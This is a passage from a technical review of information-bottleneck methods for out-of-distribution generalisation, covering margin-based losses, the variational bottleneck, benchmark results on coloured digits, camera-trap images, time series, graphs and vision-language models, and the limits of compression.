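Suppose 90% of the examples are cows and the rest are camels, shape determines the label, and the classifier has an intercept. With the exponential loss and a penalty strength of 0.1, the squared-output penalty gives both classes a margin of 1.33. The variance penalty gives cows a margin of 2.73 and camels 0.53, because it allows the average score to move towards the common class. The weight on the spurious feature is still zero, but the rarer class has less protection against other errors.

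### Margin control

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made equal margins the explicit goal. They began with a linear task in which one feature always equals the label, −1 or 1. A shortcut feature matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and another 298 features are noise. They trained a classifier on 1,000 examples with the ordinary logistic loss. It made no training errors, but its accuracy was below 40% when they reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label at test time.

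The classifier had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions through the noise features. More training would not have corrected this. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier itself depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when there are more examples than features.

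In the same task, requiring every training example to have exactly the same margin removes the problem if there are more examples than features. Each example gives a linear equation for the weights, and with that many equations the only solution uses the perfect feature alone. If there are fewer examples than features, the equations have many solutions, some of which use the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues tested four losses that favour equal margins. One follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then mirrors it, so that it penalises margins above that value as much as margins below it. Another is the squared-output penalty of spectral decoupling. They argue that equal margins explain this penalty's success better than the original theory does, because the penalty also works in their linear task, where an assumption of that theory fails. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with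 misleading backgrounds, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 70.8% to 80.5%.

They also suggest that ordinary training can have a similar effect to these losses. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay strength. The best run used large values of both and stopped early, and its losses were similar across groups. Large values may make training too unstable for the margins to keep growing. Comparing a variance penalty with ERM is therefore fair only if ERM's settings are well tuned.

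According to Puli and colleagues, the 2021 analysis leaves out extra noise dimensions and therefore concludes that ERM learns only the stable feature. That is true of gradient descent in the two-feature example, but Ahuja and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about ERM for the general model.

Equal margins, like low entropy, are a weaker safeguard in non-linear networks than in linear models, because a flexible network can output exactly −1.33 or 1.33 no matter which features it uses.

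### The variational bottleneck

The most widely known way to apply the bottleneck to neural networks keeps the representation random. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the mutual information terms, which are hard to compute, with bounds that a network can optimise. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes out the usual version. For each input $x$, the network produces a mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(x)$, then draws the representation $Z$ from the normal distribution with those parameters. The loss is

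$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[ D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x_i)\,\|\,r(z)\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x_i)} \ln q(y_i \mid z) \Big].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the representation of one input and a fixed reference distribution $r$, usually a standard normal. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Averaged over inputs, it is an upper bound on the information the representation contains about the input. The second term rewards accurate predictions by the classifier $q$.

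If the noise has a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $k$ dimensions, the divergence from the standard normal is

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac12\,\|\mu(x)\|^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}\big(\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\big).$$

Only the first term depends on the input, so the penalty again depends on the squared length of the noise-free representation. If that representation also has mean zero, the average of this term is half the total variance. The variational bottleneck with fixed noise therefore has almost the same penalty as IB-ERM. The main difference is that its classifier must use the noisy representation, so the network cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations. In the usual version, the network also sets the amount of noise for each input.

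Kirsch and colleagues tested whether penalising the squared length of the representation does anything that weight decay does not. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the same added noise and either this penalty or weight decay, then attacked them with small image changes designed to cause errors. The penalty made the networks more robust than unpenalised training did, while weight decay made them less robust, although accuracy on unaltered images was similar. These attacks change the input only slightly, so the result does not show that the penalty helps when a spurious feature moves far outside its training range.

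## What do the experiments show?

In the 2021 experiments, IB-ERM beat ERM on every task that Ahuja and colleagues classed as fully informative. It made almost no errors on a synthetic test with linear classifiers, but with coloured digits it closed less than a third of the gap to an ideal model. Later comparisons found smaller gains on real data. All these experiments use the variance penalty, which the theorem does not cover. In several of them, the spurious features also stay within their training range, so ERM must do poorly there for a different reason than the one in the theorem.

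### Linear cows and camels

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) introduced a set of small synthetic problems for linear models, one of which imitates the cow and camel pictures. Each example has five animal features, centred on 0.01 for cows and −0.01 for camels, and five background features, centred on 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the first three training environments, the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time, and 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals are cows. For testing, the experimenters shuffle the backgrounds among the examples, so the background carries no information about the animal.

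Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method, chose among them using data from the training environments, and averaged the results over 50 random datasets. They also trained an "oracle" on data with shuffled spurious features. The table gives test errors for the cow and camel problem and for a second classification problem, in which the invariant features are only partially informative.

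| Problem | Training environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% | 0% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 1% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% | 1% |

With three environments, IRM's error on cows and camels is what the background alone would give. If a share $s$ of the animals are cows and a share $g$ of the backgrounds are grass, a classifier that sees only the shuffled background is wrong with probability

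$$s(1-g) + (1-s)g.$$

This is 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments, or 45% on average. ERM did only slightly better.

ERM probably fails here because the animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features. The weights on the animal features have to grow much larger to have the same effect on the score, and training ends too early for that. A lack of support overlap does not explain the failures. Unusual combinations such as a cow on sand make up 3% of the training data, and shuffling creates no new ones, so joint support overlap holds in effect. A classifier with the lowest possible training error would therefore also be right at test.

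IB-ERM's perfect result also does not prove that it gives the background zero weight. If the animal features were rescaled to the size of the background features, a classifier could give the background half as much weight as the animal and still misclassify fewer than 0.1% of the shuffled examples. That classifier would fail if the backgrounds moved far enough outside their training range. The test shows that IB-ERM relied mainly on the animal, a weaker result than the theorem guarantees.

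With six environments, IB-ERM still worked but IB-IRM did not. IB-IRM's error averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. We would expect these figures if about three of the 50 runs succeeded and the rest relied on the background. The theorem covers both methods, so the cause must lie in training or tuning. IB-IRM has two penalty strengths to tune instead of one, and 20 random settings may be too few.

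The results on the partially informative problems mostly follow the theory. In a regression problem with three environments, ERM had a squared error of 13.4 and the oracle 10.4. IB-ERM reduced the error only to 13.0, while IRM reduced it to 11.2 and IB-IRM to 11.7. In the classification problem, no method beat guessing by much until there were six environments, and then IRM did best. Adding the bottleneck to IRM raised the average error from 14% to 19%, although the results varied so much between datasets that this difference may be due to chance.

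*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) presents a more direct method that does better on the same problems, although the comparison did not include IB-ERM. The method computes the mean or covariance of one class's inputs in each environment. Directions in which these change between environments must be spurious, so the method removes them and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. It matched the oracle on cows and camels with only a few environments, and on the partially informative problem with more than five. It must be given the number of invariant or spurious dimensions.

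### Coloured digits and photographs

Ahuja and colleagues also tested the four methods on images. The next table gives test accuracies, so higher is better.

| Task | Data used for tuning | Runs | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | Training environments | 5 | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 99.0% |
| AC-CMNIST | Training environments | 30 | 17.2% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 70.4% |
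| AC-CMNIST | Test environment | 30 | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Terra Incognita | Training environments | 3 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% | Not reported |
| COCO | None | 4 | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% | Not reported |

In the ten-class version of CS-CMNIST, the fully informative task, every picture in one training environment has the colour that matches its digit. In the other, 10% of the pictures have a random colour, and at test every picture does. IB-ERM improved on ERM by 11.5 points, but the oracle was another 27 points better, so IB-ERM closed only 30% of the gap.

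Ahuja and colleagues write that on fully informative data IB-ERM "always performs well (close to oracle)". This is true of the linear cow and camel problem but not of the coloured digits, and they report no oracle for the photographs. Tuning on test data gave almost the same accuracy, 71.7%, so the choice of validation data does not explain the gap on the digits. The search over penalty strengths may have been too coarse. If the 25 values were evenly spaced, as the paper describes, only one was below 750.

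ERM struggles on this task because some combinations of digit and colour are rare in training, so the experiment measures how well a method learns from a few exceptions. The training pictures use the same ten colours as the test pictures and can contain every combination of digit and colour, so ERM would succeed with unlimited data. But only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training pictures have an unusual colour for their digit, roughly 20 for each of the 90 unusual combinations.

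*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) independently reran the experiment and confirmed the gain, with 58.2% accuracy for ERM and 70.6% for IB-ERM. IRM reached 73.9%, much more than in 2021, probably because the colours were now used as its environments. The paper then applied its own method to the trained networks' features, removing the directions that changed with colour and refitting only the last layer. This raised ERM's accuracy to 78.5% and IB-ERM's to 81.4%. ERM's hidden features must therefore have already contained much of the information about the digit, but its last layer used it badly. Unlike IB-ERM, this method needs colour labels.

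The COCO task is closer to the situation in the theorem because the spurious feature, background colour, leaves its training range at test. In training, photographs of ten kinds of object appear on coloured backgrounds, and each kind has its own colour 80% of the time. The test backgrounds have colours that never occurred in training. IB-ERM gained 9 points over ERM with a fixed penalty strength, so the gain did not depend on tuning. Its accuracy was still only 31.7%, and without an oracle it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the backgrounds. IB-IRM did worse than IB-ERM, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to tuning.

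### One camera location

The gain on Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset, is the least certain of these. Ahuja and colleagues trained on three camera locations and tested on a fourth, L100. They report accuracies of 49.8 ± 4.4% for ERM and 56.4 ± 2.1% for IB-ERM, from three runs each. The 6.6-point difference is only one and a half times the uncertainty in ERM's score. The figures for ERM and IRM are identical to published baselines that appear in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), so Ahuja and colleagues probably did not rerun those methods.

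L100 is also where methods differ most. *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022) lists the accuracies of fifteen other methods at all four locations. These range from 41% to 60% at L100 but only from 55% to 60% at L43. IB-ERM would rank second at L100, behind Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of pictures. But a good result at L100 does not guarantee one elsewhere. Mixup beat ERM by 10 points at L100 but was 2 points worse at L46, and IRM beat ERM by 5 points at L100 but was 2 points worse at L38.

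### Which data should choose the settings?

Training methods have settings, such as the penalty strength $\gamma$, that researchers choose by measuring accuracy on held-out data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced a widely used collection of tests called DomainBed, compares three sources for this data:

1. held-out examples from the training environments;
2. a whole training environment, left out of training, with each environment taking a turn;
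3. examples from the test environment.

The third is usually called oracle selection. It is unrealistic, because a developer who had labelled test data could simply train on it.

ERM's accuracy at L100 is 50.8%, 47.5% and 59.9% under the three rules in the first version of the DomainBed results. Changing the validation data can therefore shift ERM's accuracy by 12 points, almost twice the gain from IB-ERM. ERM tuned on test data also exceeds the 56.4% that IB-ERM reached when tuned on training environments. This comparison is unfair to IB-ERM, but it shows how misleading it would be to compare scores from papers that used different rules.

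On AC-CMNIST, where the invariant features are only partially informative, the model-selection rule determines whether any method appears to work. Colour predicts 85% of the training labels correctly, and a perfect digit classifier predicts 75%. Validation on the training environments therefore favours colour by 10 points, whichever method trained the network, and all four methods have a test accuracy below 20%. DomainBed reports similar results on its version of the task. ERM and IRM both score about 10% when tuned on training environments, but 30% and 65% respectively when tuned on test data. Both also score 10% when tuned by leaving out one training environment at a time.

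IB-ERM's accuracy of 50.2% on AC-CMNIST, with test data used to select the model (oracle selection), is about what a network would get by ignoring the picture, since the two labels are about equally common. The accuracy varied between runs by 0.47 points, close to the 0.5 points that chance alone would produce with 10,000 test pictures. Most likely, the penalty was so strong that the network discarded information about both the digit and the colour, and oracle selection chose this network because the alternatives relied on the misleading colour.

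When the invariant features are fully informative, the ideal classifier has the lowest possible error in the training environments too, so the wrong classifier can no longer do better there. But validation may still fail to identify the ideal one. In the two-feature example, $X_{inv}$ and $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ both classify all held-out training data correctly, so accuracy cannot be used to select the penalty strength that leads to the first.

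### Results on time series

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison on real data that includes IB-ERM. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 paper. The study compared nine methods on recordings that change over time, such as brain signals and video. It tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the search three times. The table shows results for five of the real datasets, with settings tuned on the training environments. The last column is the accuracy ERM reaches when training and test data come from the same distribution, which the study treats as an upper limit.

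| Task | What is new at test | ERM | IB-ERM | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages (CAP) | Recording machine | 62.8% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| Sleep stages (SEDFx) | Age group | 67.3% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Imagined movements | Research group's procedure | 64.3% | 64.4% | 73.6% |
| Sign language | Signer | 53.4% | 57.3% | 86.6% |
| Physical activity | Phone or watch | 84.4% | 83.5% | 93.4% |
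| Average | | 66.4% | 67.6% | 80.2% |

IB-ERM was the only method with a higher average than ERM. Almost all of its advantage came from two datasets, sleep stages across age groups and sign language across signers. On average it closed less than a tenth of the gap to the upper limit. Its advantage was similar with oracle selection, at 69.2% against 68.3%. IB-ERM also did slightly better than ERM at forecasting electricity use and at recognising emotions in conversations, where the training data already contained the rare conditions of interest.

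The benchmark's three synthetic tasks have partially informative features, and IB-ERM failed on them, as the theory predicts. One task is to classify a signal whose high frequencies agree with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while its low frequencies agree 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tuned on the training environments, all nine methods averaged about 10% accuracy on the synthetic tasks, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When they tuned on test data, IB-ERM's average rose to only 27%, while IRM's reached 54%. Most of IRM's improvement again came from no longer relying on the misleading feature, which brought it to roughly chance level. It clearly exceeded 50% only on the frequency task, where it reached 59%.

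### Where does tuned ERM stand?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* changed how researchers judge methods like IB-ERM. It compares ERM with specialised methods after tuning them all with the same kind of random hyperparameter search, and none was clearly better than ERM on the photographic datasets. Ahuja and colleagues have since added IB-ERM and IB-IRM to the paper's codebase, DomainBed.

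In later comparisons, some methods beat tuned ERM, but often by little, and IRM does not. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ERM averages 63.3% over five photographic datasets when tuned on training environments, compared with 63.4% for Mixup, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for GroupDRO, which gives more weight to environments with high loss. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), which adds two digit datasets, ERM averages 68.7%, Mixup 69.0% and IRM 66.9%. ERM's average rank there is 12.3, in the middle of more than twenty methods.

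Even the 2024 table includes some older results. Its Terra Incognita scores for ERM, IRM and Mixup are the same as those in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), which were obtained with oracle selection. Reusing baselines saves computing time and keeps tables comparable, but it means that a recent paper may not include a recent or newly tuned ERM baseline.

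Yoshida and Naganuma's comparison of IRM variants tested IB-IRM but not IB-ERM. Across three image datasets from DomainBed, average accuracy on new environments was 76.8% for IB-IRM, 77.4% for ERM and 78.1% for plain IRM. These figures don't rank the methods, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to make the accuracies similar and then compared calibration. IB-IRM's calibration error varied less between environments than ERM's, with an average variance of 9.4 against 13.4. However, ERM's variance was slightly lower on PACS, where the environments are artistic styles such as photographs and cartoons, and another IRM variant, IRM Game, had nearly the same average variance as IB-IRM.

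### What can a score say about the theorem?

The theory makes different predictions for fully and partially informative features, so a score is evidence about the theory only when we know which type a dataset has. The type is known for synthetic datasets because their designers choose it, but for Terra Incognita and COCO, full informativeness is an assumption. If that assumption is wrong for some of Terra Incognita's camera-trap pictures, IB-ERM's gain at L100 was partly on data where its guarantee does not apply.

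A gain also does not prove that the features are fully informative, because the variance penalty can help for other reasons. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that it keeps a network from becoming overconfident about its training labels. On the partially informative coloured digits, they found that strengthening the bottleneck in IB-IRM improved both accuracy and calibration at test time. A poor score does not refute the theorem either, since the penalty may have been too weak, or the network may have computed a non-linear feature that the linear theory excludes.

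The usual benchmarks also do not measure worst-case risk. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* notes that the photographic datasets in DomainBed have only four or six environments each, too few to compare worst cases meaningfully, and warns that averages alone can mislead. The rerun on coloured digits illustrates this, because it also measured accuracy separately for each of the 100 combinations of digit and colour. IB-ERM averaged 70.6%, but its accuracy was below 1% on its worst combination and 10% on its ten worst. IB-IRM averaged 77.8%, with 32% on its ten worst combinations.

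## Does the idea carry over to non-linear networks, graphs and pretrained models?

The theorem for IB-ERM covers linear classifiers whose inputs are linear mixtures of the latent features. The relationship between inputs and latent features is far more complicated for photographs, where the features include shape and landscape, and for molecules, where they include whatever determines the molecule's effect. Researchers have still added bottlenecks to networks for images, graphs and combined image and text, but few of these studies test IB-ERM itself.

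### Why the linear proof does not transfer

In the linear model, the learner doesn't have to recover the latent features, because every linear function of them is also a linear function of the input $X$. If the mixing is non-linear, the ideal classifier is usually a non-linear function of $X$, so the learner has to include non-linear functions in its search.

But if a network can compute any function, minimising the entropy of its output does not rule out any predictions that achieve the lowest training error. As in the two-feature example, a non-linear network can output its predicted label instead of a score. On fully informative data, this gives any network with the lowest possible training error the lowest output entropy possible at that error, without changing its predictions. An entropy penalty may still help real networks, which learn some functions more easily than others, but any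 benefit would depend on the architecture and the training process, which the theorem does not describe.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest recovering the latent features first and then applying the linear method to them. The recovered features must match the true ones up to an invertible linear map. Latent features are called identifiable when the data determine them up to some harmless ambiguity of this kind, but they generally aren't identifiable when the mixing is non-linear. For example, suppose shape and landscape are two independent standard normal variables. Rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin gives another pair of independent standard normal variables, and a different mixing function turns this pair into exactly the same pictures. Nobody can therefore tell from the pictures alone which pair is real. If the rotated pair is recovered,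 no linear classifier can reproduce a boundary between cows and camels that was straight in the true features, because the rotation bends it into a spiral.

Non-linear independent component analysis, which looks for independent sources behind a non-linear mixture, removes such ambiguities with extra assumptions. A common one is that an observed variable, such as the environment, changes the distribution of the sources in sufficiently varied ways. Assuming independence is a problem here because spurious features are correlated with invariant ones in training. Some methods also recover each feature only up to a non-linear distortion of its scale, which is not enough for the linear theory. For example, if a method returns the cube of one feature and leaves the other unchanged, the boundary $Z_1 + Z_2 = 0$ becomes a curve.

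The variance penalty that replaces entropy in practice has a further weakness in non-linear networks, where a hidden layer can have low variance and still pass on every detail of the landscape. For example, ten coin tosses can be written as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1. That number has 10 bits of entropy and a variance of about 0.08, while a single toss recorded as 0 or 1 has only 1 bit but a variance of 0.25. A non-linear layer can separate the ten digits again, which a linear layer cannot do. Adding noise to the hidden layer prevents this by blurring the later digits, and the best-known methods derived from this one do use noisy representations.

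### Invariant information bottleneck

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, designed a non-linear counterpart of IB-IRM. Let $D$ be the environment that an example comes from. Their method, IIB, looks for a representation $\Phi(X)$ that maximises

$$I(\Phi(X);Y) - \lambda\, I(Y;D \mid \Phi(X)) - \beta\, I(X;\Phi(X)).$$

The first term rewards information about the label. The second is zero when the environment provides no further information about the label once the representation is known, which is the idea behind IRM. The third is the information bottleneck.

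For the first and third terms, they use the bounds of the variational bottleneck. The invariance term needs a different technique. It equals

$$I(Y;D \mid \Phi(X)) = H(Y \mid \Phi(X)) - H(Y \mid \Phi(X), D),$$

and each entropy on the right is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can reach from those inputs. So they train two predictors, one that receives only the representation and one that also receives the environment. If the second does better, the representation is not invariant, and the encoder pays a penalty proportional to the difference. This is stricter than IRMv1, and in principle it rules out the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found for the linear constraint.

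However, the difference can be very small. In the original coloured-digit task, the best predictor from digit and colour together has a loss of 0.511 bits without the environment and 0.499 with it, so the penalty is 0.012 bits times $\lambda$. The digit alone has no penalty but a loss of 0.811 bits. Ignoring the bottleneck term, $\lambda$ must exceed about 24 before the digit alone is better. Li and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 100.

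Li and colleagues justify the bottleneck on the grounds that adding a feature to a representation can never reduce its information about the input. Compression therefore favours the invariant features alone over the same features plus a spurious one. But the argument does not apply when a spurious feature replaces the invariant ones, as in Deng and Jia's counterexamples. They offer no generalisation theorem and leave non-linear theory to future work.

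Their experiments include IB-ERM as a baseline on two tasks. One is CS-CMNIST, the fully informative coloured-digit task. For the other, they drew four lines, each bright or dark, on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each class its own pattern in half of its training pictures. The test pictures had no lines. The table gives test accuracies.

| Task | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | IIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
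| CS-CMNIST | 11.2% | 58.0% | 58.5% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with lines | 65.6% | 42.7% | 69.7% | 65.8% | 71.0% |

IB-ERM beat ERM on both tasks, which supports the original claim. The size of the gain on coloured digits is doubtful, because ERM's 11% is no better than guessing among ten digits. Ahuja and colleagues and a later independent rerun both measured about 60% for ERM. IIB leads IB-IRM on that task by 2.4 points, with an uncertainty of 4.8. Li and colleagues also tested IIB without the bottleneck or the invariance term, but the scores they report for these versions on one task match those on the other to the second decimal. At least one set is probably a copying error, so we can't use them to tell which part of the method matters.

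The larger comparison of IIB with other methods covered seven DomainBed datasets but did not include IB-ERM. Each method was tuned by leaving out one training environment at a time. IIB averaged 64.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other methods. It scored highest on three datasets but below several older methods on the camera-trap images.

### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Graph data rarely come with environment labels, and both node features and graph structure can change between environments. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the distinction between fully and partially informative features to graphs. In its model, a hidden cause $C$ determines the label and produces one part of the graph, for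 example the chemical group responsible for a molecule's effect. A second hidden variable $S$ produces the rest. In the fully informative case, $S$ depends on $C$ and the environment, while in the partially informative case it depends on the label and the environment.

They conclude that an earlier method, the graph information bottleneck, can work only in the fully informative case, which agrees with the theory of IB-ERM. Their own method, CIGA, is meant for both. One network selects a subgraph $\hat G_c$, and another predicts the label from it. The first version solves

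$$\max\ I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat G_c| \le s_c} I(\hat G_c; \tilde G_c \mid Y),$$

where $\tilde G_c$ is the subgraph selected from another graph with the same label. Two molecules with the same effect should share the responsible group, whereas their remaining parts vary with the environment, so including those parts makes the two subgraphs less alike. The size limit $s_c$ prevents the network from simply selecting the whole graph. A second version needs no size limit. It also rewards information about the label in the *discarded* part, as long as the selected part remains at least as informative. This gives the network a reason to leave spurious parts out.

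The guarantee for CIGA assumes that the process which turns hidden variables into graphs is invertible and that all training environments supply equally many examples. It also assumes that the invariant features vary less within each class than the spurious ones do:

$$H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y).$$

Both of Deng and Jia's counterexamples violate this inequality. The guarantee therefore excludes cases where a spurious feature is the simpler one, much as the noise assumption does in the IB-ERM theorem.

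Chen and colleagues tested IB-IRM but not IB-ERM. The data had no environment labels, so they assigned examples to environments at random. Random environments have no systematic differences for IRM's constraint to act on, so the comparison is closer to a test of the bottleneck alone than of the two combined. On six real or semi-real datasets, IB-IRM averaged 58.3%, ERM 54.3% and the second version of CIGA 60.9%. All of IB-IRM's advantage over ERM came from a graph version of coloured digits, where it scored 39.9% and ERM 14.0%, both below what guessing would achieve on the original two-class task. Without that dataset, the averages were 62.0% for IB-IRM, 62.4% for ERM and 64.1% for CIGA. The graph information bottleneck did worse than ERM on five of the six datasets.

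*Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two principles for the fully informative case. Its method, InfoIGL, uses a "redundancy filter" to score each node and edge and scale its features by that score. Contrastive learning then moves the representations of same-class graphs together and those of different classes apart, by comparing individual graphs with one another and with the centre of each class.

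InfoIGL starts from the information bottleneck, but its loss does not penalise information. Its filter is an ordinary attention layer, which can shrink a feature without removing any information about it. Any compression probably comes from the contrastive terms, which discourage variety within a class. InfoIGL therefore shares IB-ERM's principle but does not test IB-ERM's claim, and its baselines include neither IB-ERM nor IB-IRM.

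On synthetic graphs whose size changes at test, it reportedly raised accuracy from 70.8% with ERM to 85.5%. Its two parts, the filter and contrastive learning, reached only 69.7% and 68.0% on their own. On a set of molecules tested for activity against HIV, a ranking score (the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance) rose from 63.3% to 93.2% when molecule size changed. When the molecules' basic framework changed instead, the score stayed at 72%. CIGA did worse than ERM in six of the seven comparisons by Mao and colleagues, although it had beaten ERM on every real dataset in its own paper's main comparison. Because the rankings differ this much between papers, the choice of datasets and settings may matter as much as the principle. Other graph methods apply the bottleneck more directly. *Individual and Structural Graph Information Bottlenecks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*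 (2023), for example, constrains individual representations and also uses correlations between pairs of them.

### Vision-language models

Large pretrained models differ in that they have already learned their features before anyone adds a bottleneck. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) added one to models that answer questions about images. Its main test used LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters that combines an image encoder with a 32-layer language model.

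They inserted the bottleneck after layer 24, during the stage of training that teaches the model to follow instructions. One small network handles the image tokens and another the text tokens. As in the usual variational bottleneck, the network turns each token's representation $z$ into a random version $\tilde z$. The later layers then receive the average of the two,

$$\hat z = \tfrac12 (z + \tilde z).$$

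The reference distribution in the penalty is either a fixed standard normal or a normal distribution learned during training. The bottleneck increases the number of parameters by up to 1.5% and the training time by about 20%, but it hardly slows the trained model.

Oh and colleagues created distribution shifts by blurring images or adding noise and frost, and by altering the questions with typing errors, missing words or translation into Arabic, Greek or Hindi. GPT-4o graded the answers relative to reference answers. The table gives average scores on 90 image-question pairs and their altered versions.

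| Test questions | Ordinary training | Bottleneck, fixed reference | Bottleneck, learned reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Image altered | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Text altered | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |

The bottleneck lowered scores slightly on unaltered questions and raised them by up to about two points on altered ones. Weight decay reduced the score to 59.5 when both image and text were altered. In that condition, the bottleneck helped another model, Prism-7B, more, raising its score from 53.8 to 63.2. In a separate test of recognising whether particular objects were present in an image, the fixed-reference version raised LLaVA's accuracy on altered images from 84.1% to 85.0%. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks hardly changed.

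This work shares IB-ERM's principle but does not test its claim. Blur and typing errors do not predict the right answer in training, so the experiments measure sensitivity to unfamiliar noise, not reliance on a misleading correlation. Oh and colleagues say that the bottleneck alone does not guarantee generalisation to completely different domains.

It is also unclear how much the bottleneck compresses. The penalty limits the information in $\tilde z$, but the later layers also receive half of the original $z$. If $\tilde z$ were pure noise from the reference distribution, the penalty would be zero and the later layers would still receive $z$ with added noise. Part of the gain may therefore come from training with noise. The theoretical explanation is incomplete too. Oh and colleagues link robustness to a measure of how far the dependence between questions and answers weakens under a shift.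 That measure fell from 0.026 to 0.025 with the fixed reference and to 0.021 with the learned one, yet the fixed reference gave better answers to the altered questions.

Another use is detecting AI-generated images. A detector trained on one image generator's output may learn what the pictures show instead of how they were made, and then fail on other generators. In *EIB-Net*, Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026) select the smoothest patch of each picture, where generators tend to leave the clearest traces, and pass it through a variational bottleneck. After training on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, their detector averaged 81% accuracy on seven other generators, against 72% for a standard network. They report that removing the bottleneck reduced accuracy on new generators, but the choice of patch also contributes to the gain. This study also shares only the general principle with information-bottleneck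 empirical risk minimisation.

### When compression removes useful information

A bottleneck can also discard features needed for prediction. Suppose a binary feature, equally likely to be 0 or 1, changes the probability of a label from 50% to 55% or 45%. Keeping the feature adds 1 bit to the representation but reduces uncertainty about the label by only 0.007 bits. If the loss adds a penalty of $\beta$ per bit, minimising it will not keep an exact copy of the feature when $\beta$ exceeds 0.007. A feature that changes the probability to 95% or 5% reduces the uncertainty by 0.71 bits, so it can be kept under a penalty about a hundred times larger. The penalty therefore favours features that predict strongly in training, whether or not they are invariant. The theorem for IB-ERM avoids this problem with an exact risk threshold, which excludes any classifier that has lost a necessary feature,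 but the weighted sum used in practice does not enforce that threshold.

*Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about materials science, where datasets are small and measurements noisy. The variational bottleneck applies the same compression penalty to every dimension of a representation. A weak but genuine signal looks much like noise, so a tight bottleneck removes both and a loose one keeps both. The paper proposes separating signal from noise with a second encoder, then searching the supposed noise again for features the first pass missed. This is a criticism of the general principle and does not involve IB-ERM's guarantee.

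Experiments with other bottlenecks show that the useful range of settings can be narrow. When Li and colleagues classified rotated digits with a non-linear predictor, raising $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut IIB's accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%, while changing $\lambda$ a hundredfold changed accuracy by only half a point. In the vision-language model, training failed to converge when the compressed version $\tilde z$ made up three quarters or more of what the later layers received, or when Oh and colleagues placed the bottleneck in an early layer. They suspect that a model cannot easily produce a valid answer from the compressed representation alone.

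Information that does not help predict the label can still be useful for other purposes, such as helping a hospital's classifier reject pictures it was never meant to see. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal bottleneck makes this harder when all the training data come from one domain. If every training picture is an X-ray, the features that identify it as an X-ray do not help distinguish between diseases. When those features are independent of the ones that determine the class, the most compressed representation that still predicts the label contains no information about them. A classifier that uses this representation may then confidently assign a disease to a picture of a handwritten digit.

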